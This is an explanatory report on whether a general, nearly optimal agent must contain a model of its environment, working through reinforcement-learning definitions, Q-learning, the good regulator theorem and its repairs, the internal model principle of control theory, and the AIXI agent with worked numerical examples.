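# Must a general, nearly optimal agent contain a model of its environment?

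## What do "general agent", "nearly optimal" and "contains a model" mean?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information from its environment and chooses actions in response. A model of the environment is anything the agent could use to work out what would happen if it took different actions, such as the rules of chess inside a chess program, or a robot's floor plan together with an estimate of how often its wheels slip. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a numerical reward, engineers have built good agents both with and without such models. People have long disagreed about whether an agent could do well at nearly everything without a model.

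One comes from planning. A traveller who must choose between two roads, and cannot try both, seems to need some idea of where each of them goes. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind works this way, with "small-scale models" of reality that it uses to anticipate events, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recount in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*

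The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the other side, arguing in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that the world is its own best model. It is always up to date and includes every detail, he wrote, so a robot needs to sense it in the right way and often enough. His first robot, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, added up the forces and moved in the resulting direction. That was enough to keep it from hitting people and furniture. Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, found and fetched soda cans even though its programmers didn't let it keep any state for longer than three seconds.

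These robots are good evidence about tasks where the sensors can detect everything that matters, but weaker evidence about the traveller, who cannot sense the far end of a road. An agent can also take a middle course that neither intuition mentions, remembering how well each choice turned out but not what the choice led to. Much of practical reinforcement learning works this way, and the open question is how far it can go.

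Two recent theorems seem to give incompatible answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that an agent with no environment model can come arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour across a huge class of environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at enough goals has a model that an outsider can compute from its behaviour. Since both results are proved, the key terms must have different meanings in the two papers.

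### The loop and the score

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is everything that has passed between the two sides before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. An environment $\nu$ is a rule of the same kind for percepts: it gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each next percept, given the whole past and the latest action. Put a policy and an environment together and every possible history has a definite probability, which is the product of the two rules over all the steps:

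$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\,\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

The agent wants reward, and it wants it soon. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how soon: each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by $\gamma$. The return from step $t$ onward is

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ only keeps the total between 0 and 1. An agent that receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1.

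A runner can move left or right along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with an exit beyond C. A move left from A hits the wall. Entering the exit gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0, including those after the exit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a runner that starts in A and heads right collects the rewards 0, 0, 1 and then zeros, so its return is $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$. The return is 0.09 from B and 0.1 from C.

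Most environments involve chance, so theorists work with averages. The value $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ of a policy is its expected return given the history so far, and the optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the best that any policy could expect from the same point. The action-value $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t},a_t)$ is the expected return if the agent takes the action $a_t$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

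$$Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t},a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{e_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid h_{<t}a_t)}\big[(1-\gamma)r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{1:t})\big]$$

Both sides of this equation are the same number, but an agent can find it in two ways, and much of the dispute about models concerns the difference between them. To calculate the right-hand side, the agent needs $\nu$ or an estimate of it, because it has to average over the percepts that might come next. To estimate the left-hand side, it could instead take the action many times in similar circumstances and average the returns it got.

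Discounting also limits how far ahead an agent has to care. The effective horizon for a tolerance $\eta$ is the smallest number of steps $H$ after which all remaining reward adds at most $\eta$ to the return, even if every later step gives the maximum reward. With the discounting above, the most that remaining reward can add is $\gamma^H$. For a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

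"Nearly optimal" can now have an exact meaning, and unfortunately it has two. Kim and Lee use an absolute gap in value. Their agent is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that in every environment of the class, with probability one,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big] \le \varepsilon$$

There is no deadline in this formula: the agent may blunder for a very long time first. And both values start from the history that the agent has really produced, so an agent that locked itself out of the best part of the world in its first week is up against only what is still within reach. The size of $\varepsilon$ matters too. No policy in the corridor can earn more than 0.1, so a runner that walks into the left-hand wall for ever is 0.1-optimal. (Kim and Lee's guarantee is not empty in this way, since they can make $\varepsilon$ as small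 as they like by adjusting the agent's settings.)

Richens and colleagues measure a relative shortfall in the chance of success. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for each goal in question, it succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability that the best possible policy would. They do not discount, so a late arrival fully satisfies a goal such as "eventually reach the exit". By this measure the wall-walker is as bad as an agent can be, with $\delta = 1$, while a runner that delays for a million steps and then walks to the exit is perfect. On the discounted measure, that runner has almost no value when it sets out. An agent can therefore be nearly optimal in either sense without being nearly optimal in the other.

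### When the present state is enough

In the corridor, what happens next depends on the runner's current cell and action, not on how the runner got there. This is the Markov property. An environment with this property, together with a reward and a discount factor, is a Markov decision process. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ describes its dynamics by giving the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

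Richens and colleagues use this setting but leave out the reward and discount because goals replace them. They also assume that the agent sees the full state, the number of states is finite, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The corridor doesn't meet the last condition because nothing leads back from the exit. A trapdoor that dropped the runner from the exit back into A would fix this.

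If we now add a lever in cell A that unlocks the exit, the runner can no longer tell from being in cell C whether moving right will be rewarded, because C looks the same whether or not it has pulled the lever. It needs to remember whether it pulled the lever, which may have happened a thousand steps earlier. General reinforcement learning, the theory to which Kim and Lee contribute, covers environments like this and much harder ones. Aslanides (2016) explains in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with working demonstrations of the theory's main agents, that the theory does not require percepts to be Markov or the environment to be free of inescapable traps.

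Aslanides also points out that one can always restore the Markov property by including enough of the history in the state. But if the state is the entire history, no state ever occurs twice, so a learner that keeps a table with one row per state never returns to any row. The table also grows quickly, since 2 actions and 10 possible percepts give over ten trillion histories of length ten. An agent in this setting can learn only by assuming that some histories resemble others, and much of the theory is about which of these assumptions are safe.

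The line between the settings is less sharp for an agent that is still learning its environment than for one that already knows it. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that history is still useful to an agent that sees the full state but does not yet know the dynamics, because past transitions help identify them. For example, a runner new to the corridor can find out how slippery the floor is only from the steps it has already taken.

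### General over environments, or over goals

An agent can be general in the sense that it would learn to do well in whatever environment it was placed. The universal agents that Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg began to study are general in this sense. The main example is Hutter's AIXI, which plans using a weighted average of a whole class of environments. This class typically includes every environment that a computer program could generate, and the agent does not know which one it is in. It is not told a goal either. It receives reward as part of its percept and has to discover what brings that reward.

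An agent can also be general because it can pursue many different goals in one environment. Its policy then maps each pair of history and goal to an action. In the corridor with the trapdoor, the goals might be "reach C", "reach C, then A, then the exit", or "reach A twice or the exit once". Richens and colleagues study agents of this kind. They treat the policy as fixed and assume nothing about how the agent acquired its skill, or even that it was trained.

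Neither kind of generality implies the other. A universal learner that has just started learning is bad at the corridor and at everything else. A policy that handles every goal in the corridor perfectly may fail if the exit moves. Engineers usually want both kinds. In Zhu's formulation, a single policy should earn a high expected reward averaged over both environments and tasks, where the agent is told the task but must infer the environment. The two theorems each cover a different kind of generality.

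### Four ways to contain a model

Suppose the runner has learned the corridor and stores only a table of action values, one number for each cell and move. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no slipping, the finished table looks like this:

| Cell | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.0729 | 0.081 |
| B | 0.0729 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.081 | 0.1 |

The runner acts by finding the row for its current cell and taking the move with the larger number. Whether it contains a model of the corridor depends on which of four things we mean by "contains a model".

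**An explicit model** is a component that predicts percepts or states and that the agent consults when it acts. Li and colleagues remark that the designers of such agents decide where the model is and how the agent learns it, so its presence is no mystery. The runner has no such component. Its numbers are forecasts of return, not of percepts or states, and the entry 0.09 contains no reference to cell C.

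**Planning on a model** means running it forward under several courses of action and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. The runner only compares two stored numbers, so it does not plan. An agent can also have an explicit model without planning on it. For example, a runner in a dark corridor could use a small motion predictor to keep track of which cell it is in, then look up its move in the same table as before. Conversely, Richens and colleagues cite work suggesting that some networks trained without any model component still learn to plan.

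**A recoverable model** is an estimate of the transition probabilities that someone can compute from the agent's policy, whether or not the agent uses such an estimate itself. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model of this kind, and they note that their theorem leaves open whether the agent plans with it. The runner's whole policy is "right, right, right". If the floor were so slippery that half of all moves failed, the best policy would still be "right, right, right", so the policy carries no information about the slipping.

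The table contains more information than the policy. Dividing the entry for moving right from A by the discount factor gives 0.081 / 0.9 = 0.09, which is the best value in row B, so moving right from A must lead to B. An investigator who knew the discount factor and the reward rule could reconstruct the entire corridor in this way. But the method works only because the three cells have different values and every move has one certain result. In a maze with two cells equally far from the exit, the investigator could not tell those cells apart by their values, and if a move could lead to several cells, a single number for that move would not be enough to work out the probability of each. Whether a model is recoverable therefore depends on what the investigator may look at and how many goals the agent can pursue. A runner that could accept any goal in the corridor would reveal far more through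 its choices alone, because an investigator could set one goal after another and see which way it turned. Richens and colleagues build their proof on that idea.

**A predictive state** is an internal state of the agent that keeps every distinction needed for prediction, so two histories that lead to different futures must leave the agent in different internal states. In the plain corridor, the runner meets this requirement easily, because prediction requires only its current cell, which the percept already gives it. In the corridor with the lever, it does not, because its row for C is the same whether or not the exit is open. With one bit of memory for the lever and a table of six rows instead of three, it meets the requirement again, although it still stores no transition probabilities.

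Li and colleagues define a related idea in a way that experimenters can test in neural networks. They say that a network contains a world model if some simple function, for instance a linear one, maps its internal activations to a simplified picture of the world, such as the position of a robot vacuum cleaner on a floor plan. They call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function could produce the same picture directly from the input, which rules out the runner in the plain corridor. Their definition doesn't cover the effects of actions, so a network could satisfy it by tracking where things are, without being able to predict what would happen if it pushed them.

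Researchers disagree about whether behaviour alone can show that a system contains a model. Li and colleagues deny that even perfect performance shows this. They point out that a lookup table could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe from the list of moves, and that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Richens and colleagues would have to say that a similar table contains a model if it listed a good action for every history and every goal, because the transition probabilities can be recovered from it. Li and colleagues' stricter usage seems better for asking how a system works, or whether it will cope with inputs unlike those in its tests. However, a theorem about *all* competent agents cannot assume anything about their internal workings, so it can be expected to show at most that a model can be recovered from the agent's policy.

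Other sources use "model" even more loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts explicit models, which simulate the dynamics, with implicit ones, which spread knowledge of the world through learned representations. Zhu calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and adds that one can view even a bare policy as implicitly containing a model. But if every policy counts, the answer to the question in the title is trivially yes.

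### What "model-free" rules out

A model-free agent learns values or actions directly from experience, with no explicit model in between. The standard example is Q-learning, which is how the runner could have filled in its table. After moving from state $s$ by action $a$, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[(1-\gamma)r + \gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

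Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Say the entry for moving right from B is still 0, the best entry in row C is already 0.1, and $\alpha$ is one half. The runner moves right from B, lands in C, and raises the entry to 0.045. The next time it makes the move, the entry rises to 0.0675, and further repeats bring it towards 0.09. Each time, the runner uses the fact that it landed in C for one update and then discards it.

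In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) thought it difficult to turn this into a hard and fast rule. Roughly, they wrote, model-based learners keep some information about transitions, while model-free learners keep only information about values. For their proofs they instead used a rule about memory, which they called "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive". A full transition table for $S$ states and $A$ actions has $S^2A$ entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. They call a learner model-free if the memory it needs always grows more slowly than that. For a maze with 100 cells and 4 moves, the transition table has 40,000 entries, while a table of action values has 400.

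By this standard they proved in 2006 that their model-free algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, acts nearly optimally in any finite Markov decision process on all but a limited number of steps, with memory that grows only as $SA$. So an agent that sees the full state and has a single reward to maximise does not need an explicit model. If a general agent does need one, that must be because it is general.

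The definition by memory gives some odd results, as its inventors admitted. In a maze where moves never fail, a complete map only has to list the next cell for each cell and move, so it too takes 400 entries. A learner designed for such mazes could store that map, plan with it, and still count as model-free. The definition does not apply in the history-based setting, which has no fixed number of states to count.

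The rougher idea that a model-free learner keeps only information about values also fails for agents that use histories, because an agent whose policy depends on the whole past has a record of every transition it has experienced. Kim and Lee call their agent model-free in the narrower sense that no part of it predicts the next percept. It predicts its own return instead.

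## Did the good regulator theorem already prove that a model is needed?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seemed to settle the question more than half a century before these two theorems, but it proved something much weaker than its title, which became a slogan. The short paper comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby claimed that model-making was no longer optional but compulsory, and that the brain must therefore model its environment, because it regulates for its owner's survival.

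### The theorem and its proof

A system is in some state $s$, with a fixed probability $p(s)$ for each state. The regulator responds with an action $r$, chosen with probability $p(r \mid s)$, and the two together determine an outcome $z = \psi(r,s)$. (In Conant and Ashby's examples a separate disturbance acts on the system, but their proof lets the regulator respond directly to $s$, so we can treat $s$ as the disturbance.) A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

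$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if it is a fair coin toss. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the state, $r = h(s)$. "Simplest" here means only that the regulator has no unnecessary randomness.

In this example, a house faces three equally likely kinds of weather, and a regulator can respond in three ways. The entries are indoor temperatures in degrees Celsius.

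| Weather | Open the window | Run the heater | Close the shutters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| Mild | 18 | 25 | 18 |
| Hot | 30 | 35 | 18 |

Suppose the regulator closes the shutters on cold and mild days, but on hot days tosses a coin to decide whether to open the window or close the shutters. The house is then at 18 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 30 with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. Always opening the window on hot days would give 0.92 bits and always closing the shutters would give 0, so the coin toss is worse than the better of the two fixed choices.

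That is true in general because entropy is concave. If the regulator mixes two actions in some state, with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$ that the two pure choices would produce, and

$$H\big(qP_1 + (1-q)P_2\big) \ge q\,H(P_1) + (1-q)\,H(P_2)$$

The inequality is strict when $P_1$ and $P_2$ differ and $q$ is neither 0 nor 1. The right-hand side is never lower than the smaller of the two entropies, so one of the pure choices gives lower entropy than the mixture. An optimal regulator can therefore only mix actions that lead to the same outcome, such as the heater and the shutters on a cold day. Conant and Ashby dismiss this mixing as unnecessary complexity. Without it, each state has exactly one action, which completes the proof.

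### Why the slogan doesn't follow

The regulator that closes the shutters every day is optimal and deterministic. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense, even though it would work just as well without a weather sensor. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) raises this objection, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls it the theorem's "classic pitfall".

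The table has three other optimal regulators that are equally simple by Conant and Ashby's standard. One runs the heater when it is cold, opens the window when it is mild and closes the shutters when it is hot, so its actions reveal the weather. The theorem doesn't favour this regulator over the constant one, so a good regulator may carry all the information about the disturbance or none.

Even the informative regulator does nothing that most people would call modelling, because it receives the true state as input and does not have to infer it. A regulator that merely copied its input to its output could qualify. Li and colleagues add that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. The theorem's measure of success, low entropy, is also odd, because a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would achieve the minimum.

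Conant and Ashby acknowledged part of this, noting that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though only needlessly complex ones. But in their paper's opening summary they claim an isomorphism, which normally means a one-to-one correspondence, while the mapping $h$ in their proof may send every state to the same action.

The claim that every good regulator must have a model can be preserved by defining "model" more loosely. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret an agent in internal state $x$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states that accompany $x$ in that set. They prove, for deterministic systems, that these beliefs always update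 consistently with what the agent senses.

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so a single belief that never changes. They accept this, call such models trivial, and don't conclude that designers must start by building a model. The observer also needs to know the environment's dynamics to work out the doorstop's belief, so nobody could learn the dynamics from the doorstop. The theorem is about how we may describe a regulator, and it doesn't give us a model that we could recover from one.

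### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggested that the 1970 paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a work of mathematics. He then looked for conditions under which the title's claim would be true.

His first change is to give the regulator only partial data $x$ about the state and have it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two observations lead to the same posterior $P(s \mid x)$, the probabilities of the hidden states given the data, the regulator faces the same decision problem after both. The simplest optimal regulator therefore acts the same way in both cases, *as if* it had calculated the posterior and then discarded the data.

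Wentworth wasn't sure that this would also work for entropy, where the choices interact. An outcome that is perfectly predictable on each of two kinds of day can still be unpredictable overall. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves that this works for entropy too, again by concavity. But both results are only about behaviour, and the regulator that always closes the shutters also satisfies them.

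The more important change splits the regulator's information into two parts. The regulator first receives data $X$, stores a summary $M$, and loses access to $X$. Later it receives a second input $Y$, which determines which "game" it is playing, and it must choose its action using only $M$ and $Y$.

Suppose, for example, that a gardener hears the evening forecast and may keep only a short note of it. In the morning she will learn the cost of covering her plants, as a fraction $c$ of the value a frost would destroy. Her best policy is to cover them if the probability of frost is greater than $c$. There are three possible forecasts, which imply frost probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9.

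If $c$ is always 0.5, the note only needs to contain "cover" or "don't cover", which is a stored action and hardly a model. If $c$ can also be 0.25, the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.4 require different actions when it is, so the note must distinguish all three forecasts. If forecasts can imply any probability and $c$ can be anything between 0 and 1, any two different probabilities have a possible value of $c$ between them, so the note must specify the exact chance of frost.

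Wentworth's general condition has the same form. For any two observations that lead to different posteriors, there must be a game in which the best action differs, so an optimal regulator's summary must differ whenever the posterior does. He also requires the summary to contain as little information as possible without hurting performance, so it cannot differ when the posterior is the same. The gardener's summary, for example, cannot include which radio station she was listening to. Together, the two requirements make the summary $M$ equivalent to the posterior, though the regulator may encode it in any way, such as odds instead of percentages.

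The most important assumption is that the regulator could face a variety of games and learns too late which one it is in. Without that variety, a gardener with a tiny notebook could act optimally after writing down one word. The limit on memory matters less. It rules out a gardener who keeps a recording of the whole forecast, which would contain everything relevant without her ever having worked out a probability. Richens and colleagues' later theorem depends on a variety of goals in much the same way.

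The condition is demanding, since every difference in belief must affect some decision the regulator might face. A theorem of this kind probably needs a condition almost as strong. Nayebi makes the general point that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

The summary also need not describe how the environment works. The gardener's note gives the probability of frost tonight, but it contains nothing about how frost forms or what covering the plants does to them. In the previous section's terms, it is more like a predictive state than a set of transition probabilities. So Wentworth's theorem shows that a regulator facing enough games must keep track of what it has learned about the hidden state, which is much more than Conant and Ashby showed. It doesn't show that the regulator stores the rules by which the world changes.

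### The internal model principle

In the 1970s, control engineers proved a different necessity result, which does concern dynamics. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) considered a controller that must remove an error completely and keep doing so when the plant (the system being controlled) changes slightly. They proved that such a controller needs feedback from the quantity it regulates and a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

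The simplest case is a constant disturbance. Suppose that cold weather would hold a house $d = 4$ degrees below its target, and that a heater at setting $u$ warms it by $gu$ degrees once the temperature has settled. The remaining error is $e = d - gu$. A proportional controller sets the heater in proportion to the current error, $u = ke$. Substituting this and solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{d}{1+gk}$$

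With $g = 1$ and $k = 3$, the house stays 1 degree too cold, a quarter of the original disturbance. Boyd's lecture *Integral action* derives the same fraction for a heated plate. The error cannot reach zero, because at zero error the controller would switch the heater off.

An integral controller adds up past errors instead. Say that once an hour, after the house has settled, it raises the setting by half the current error:

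$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \tfrac{1}{2}e_t$$

If the heater is off at the start, the errors are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on towards zero, while the setting climbs to 4 and stays there. The controller can hold the heater on at zero error because it has a memory.

A cruder method, fixing the heater at 4 with no feedback, gives the same result until the plant changes. If dust halves the heater's effect ($g = 0.5$), the fixed setting leaves the house 2 degrees too cold and the proportional controller leaves it 1.6 degrees too cold. The integral controller keeps raising the setting until it reaches 8, where the error is zero again. Conant and Ashby had called control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since an error has to occur before the controller can react. That may be true when the regulator can observe the disturbance directly and the plant never changes, but Francis and Wonham showed that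 feedback is necessary once the plant can change.

The integral controller contains a model in the sense that, when the error is zero, its memory follows the same rule as the disturbance. A constant disturbance obeys $d_{t+1} = d_t$, and the memory then obeys $u_{t+1} = u_t$. To cancel a different kind of disturbance, the controller needs a copy of a different rule. If the weather pulled the house down by one further degree every hour, the controller above (with $g = 1$) would settle 2 degrees behind, and it would need a second memory for the rate of change to remove that error. For a disturbance that rises and falls in a daily cycle, it would need an internal oscillator with a period of one day.

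This principle does prove that a controller must model dynamics, but the model can be very small. A single stored number is enough for the house, and that number doesn't describe the walls, the heater or the reason for the cold. The principle also requires knowing in advance what class of signals the controller will face.

The demand for *exact* regulation matters even more here, because a nearly optimal agent may leave a small gap. With $k = 99$, the proportional controller leaves only 0.04 of the 4 degrees, and it has no memory. Some systems don't allow such a high gain. In Boyd's heated plate, where heat passes through three lags in series, a proportional gain of 10 or more makes the loop unstable, so at least one eleventh of the disturbance remains. But this limit comes from the plate, and the internal model principle doesn't rule out a memoryless controller that is good enough.

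The classical theorem is also restricted to linear systems. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that engineers have extended it to some nonlinear systems under additional assumptions about their structure, but that no equally general nonlinear version is available. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that requires only sets and functions, not linearity. But he assumes, among other things, that once the system is on target, the controller runs without further influence from the plant.

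Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, object that many ordinary controllers break this assumption. A thermostat that keeps a draughty room between 19 and 21 degrees must keep reacting to draughts even while the temperature is in range. They also find it hard to justify another assumption in this line of work, that in the long run each state of the environment determines the state of the plant and controller. Wonham thought the principle captured only a "primitive" intelligence, and left adaptation and learning as open problems.

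## How does AIXI use its model, and what has been proved about it?

The internal model principle applies to a controller whose designer knows in advance what kind of disturbance to expect. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, works without that knowledge. It predicts using a weighted average of all computable environments, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

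### A prior over programs

The predictor comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Take a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program, and write its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A given program of 3 bits then comes up with probability 1/8, and one of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the output of this random program begins with $x$:

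$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum includes every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and each extra bit in a program halves its weight. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, traces this to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has low complexity, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Complexity depends somewhat on the choice of computer. If a 10-bit program can translate from one computer to another, the shortest programs grow by at most 10 bits and their weights shrink by a factor of at most 1,024. Hutter treated the choice of computer as unimportant, but it turned out to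 matter for agents.

An agent needs a predictor that takes its actions into account, so the programs must read actions and write percepts. It is often easier to attach the weights to environments instead of programs. This gives the mixture environment:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}), \qquad w(\nu) \propto 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The double bar means "if these are the actions", and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment $\nu$. For plain sequence prediction, the program sum and the weighted average agree up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes. (Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities can add up to less than 1. The theory has ways of dealing with this.)

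When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability it gave to that percept, then rescales:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

An environment gains weight if it predicted the percept better than the average. AIXI never picks one environment as the true one, though one may end up with almost all the weight.

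### From predictions to an action

AIXI is the optimal policy for the environment $\xi$. In the notation of action-values, it takes the action $a$ that maximises $Q^*_\xi(h_{<t},a)$. Hutter's original version has a last step $m$ and no discounting, and written out in full it is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_t+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

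This formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds the weights of all programs $q$ that would output exactly the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_m$ given the actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$. The percepts before step $t$ have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that got one of them wrong. The square bracket is the total reward from step $t$ to step $m$. Each $\sum$ over a percept averages over what the environment might do, and each $\max$ picks the agent's best action.

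The maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees $e_t$ before choosing $a_{t+1}$. If all the maxima came first, the agent would commit to a fixed list of actions. The formula has no separate learning rule, since the agent learns because the programs have to match the history. With discounting, the bracket becomes the discounted return and the rest of the formula stays the same.

In this report's terms, $\xi$ is an explicit model, and AIXI uses it to plan. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the updated mixture AIXI's "world model". In 2003, Hutter called universal agents "model-free", but he meant that they have no built-in assumptions about their particular environment.

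### Two levers

Suppose that only two environments are possible, and each has two levers.

| Environment | Program length | Raw weight | Normalised weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The raw weights add up to 5/32, and dividing by this total gives 0.8 and 0.2. Either lever will reveal which environment the agent is in, after which it can collect a reward of 1 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and returns scaled as before, pulling left first is worth

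$$Q^*_\xi(\text{left}) = 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.98$$

Pulling right first is worth $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.92$, so AIXI pulls left. If the reward is 0, the new weight of L is $0.8 \times 0 / 0.2 = 0$ and the weight of R is $0.2 \times 1 / 0.2 = 1$, so AIXI pulls the right lever from then on.

Chance makes the change of mind slower. Say that the better lever pays 1 with probability 0.75 and the worse one with probability 0.25. After a first reward of 0 from the left lever, L has a weight proportional to $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$ and R has one proportional to $0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.15$, or 0.57 and 0.43 after rescaling. AIXI pulls left again. A second 0 brings the weights to 0.31 and 0.69, and now it switches. (Both levers are equally informative here, so AIXI can simply pull the one that looks better.)

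### Predictions along the path taken

In the version without chance, if R is the true environment, the mixture assigns the first reward of 0 a probability of only 0.2, but predicts everything afterwards with certainty. Something similar happens with any number of environments. The product of the probabilities that $\xi$ assigned, step by step, to the percepts that actually came is the probability it assigned to the whole sequence. This product can never fall below $w(\mu)$, because the true environment $\mu$ is one of the terms in the mixture and a deterministic $\mu$ gives the sequence probability 1.

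If the environment has a weight of 0.2, $\xi$ can therefore give the actual percept a probability of one half or less at most twice, however long the agent runs, because a third time would bring the product down to 0.125 or lower, which is below the weight. For an environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$, the limit is twenty times.

No predictor can foresee a fair coin toss, so in environments with chance, predictions have to be compared with the true probabilities. The ratio of $\xi$'s probability for the whole sequence to $\mu$'s is still at least $w(\mu)$. Hutter reports a bound that Solomonoff proved for sequences of zeros and ones. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all steps, have an expected total of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, that is about 35 plus the constant. Because the total is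 finite, the expected squared difference must shrink to zero over time.

The argument survives when the agent acts, because actions enter only as conditions. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the version that matters for returns. For any policy $\pi$ and any environment $\mu$ with positive prior weight,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

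with probability one, on the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$. An agent that predicts with $\xi$ thus comes to know how well its own policy will do. The positive weight is the grain-of-truth condition, and without it the proof has nothing to start from.

### Why the other paths can stay unknown

Knowing the value of one's own policy is different from having a good policy. Change the payoffs so that the left lever always pays 0.5, in both environments, while the right lever still pays 0 in L and 1 in R. The weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. Pulling left for ever is worth 0.5. Trying the right lever once, and then using whichever lever is better, is worth

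$$(1-\gamma)\times 0.2 + \gamma\,(0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.2 + 0.4\gamma$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this comes to 0.56, so AIXI tries the right lever even though the left one looks better for the next step. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. Information has value in its planning because the agent's later actions can depend on what it finds out.

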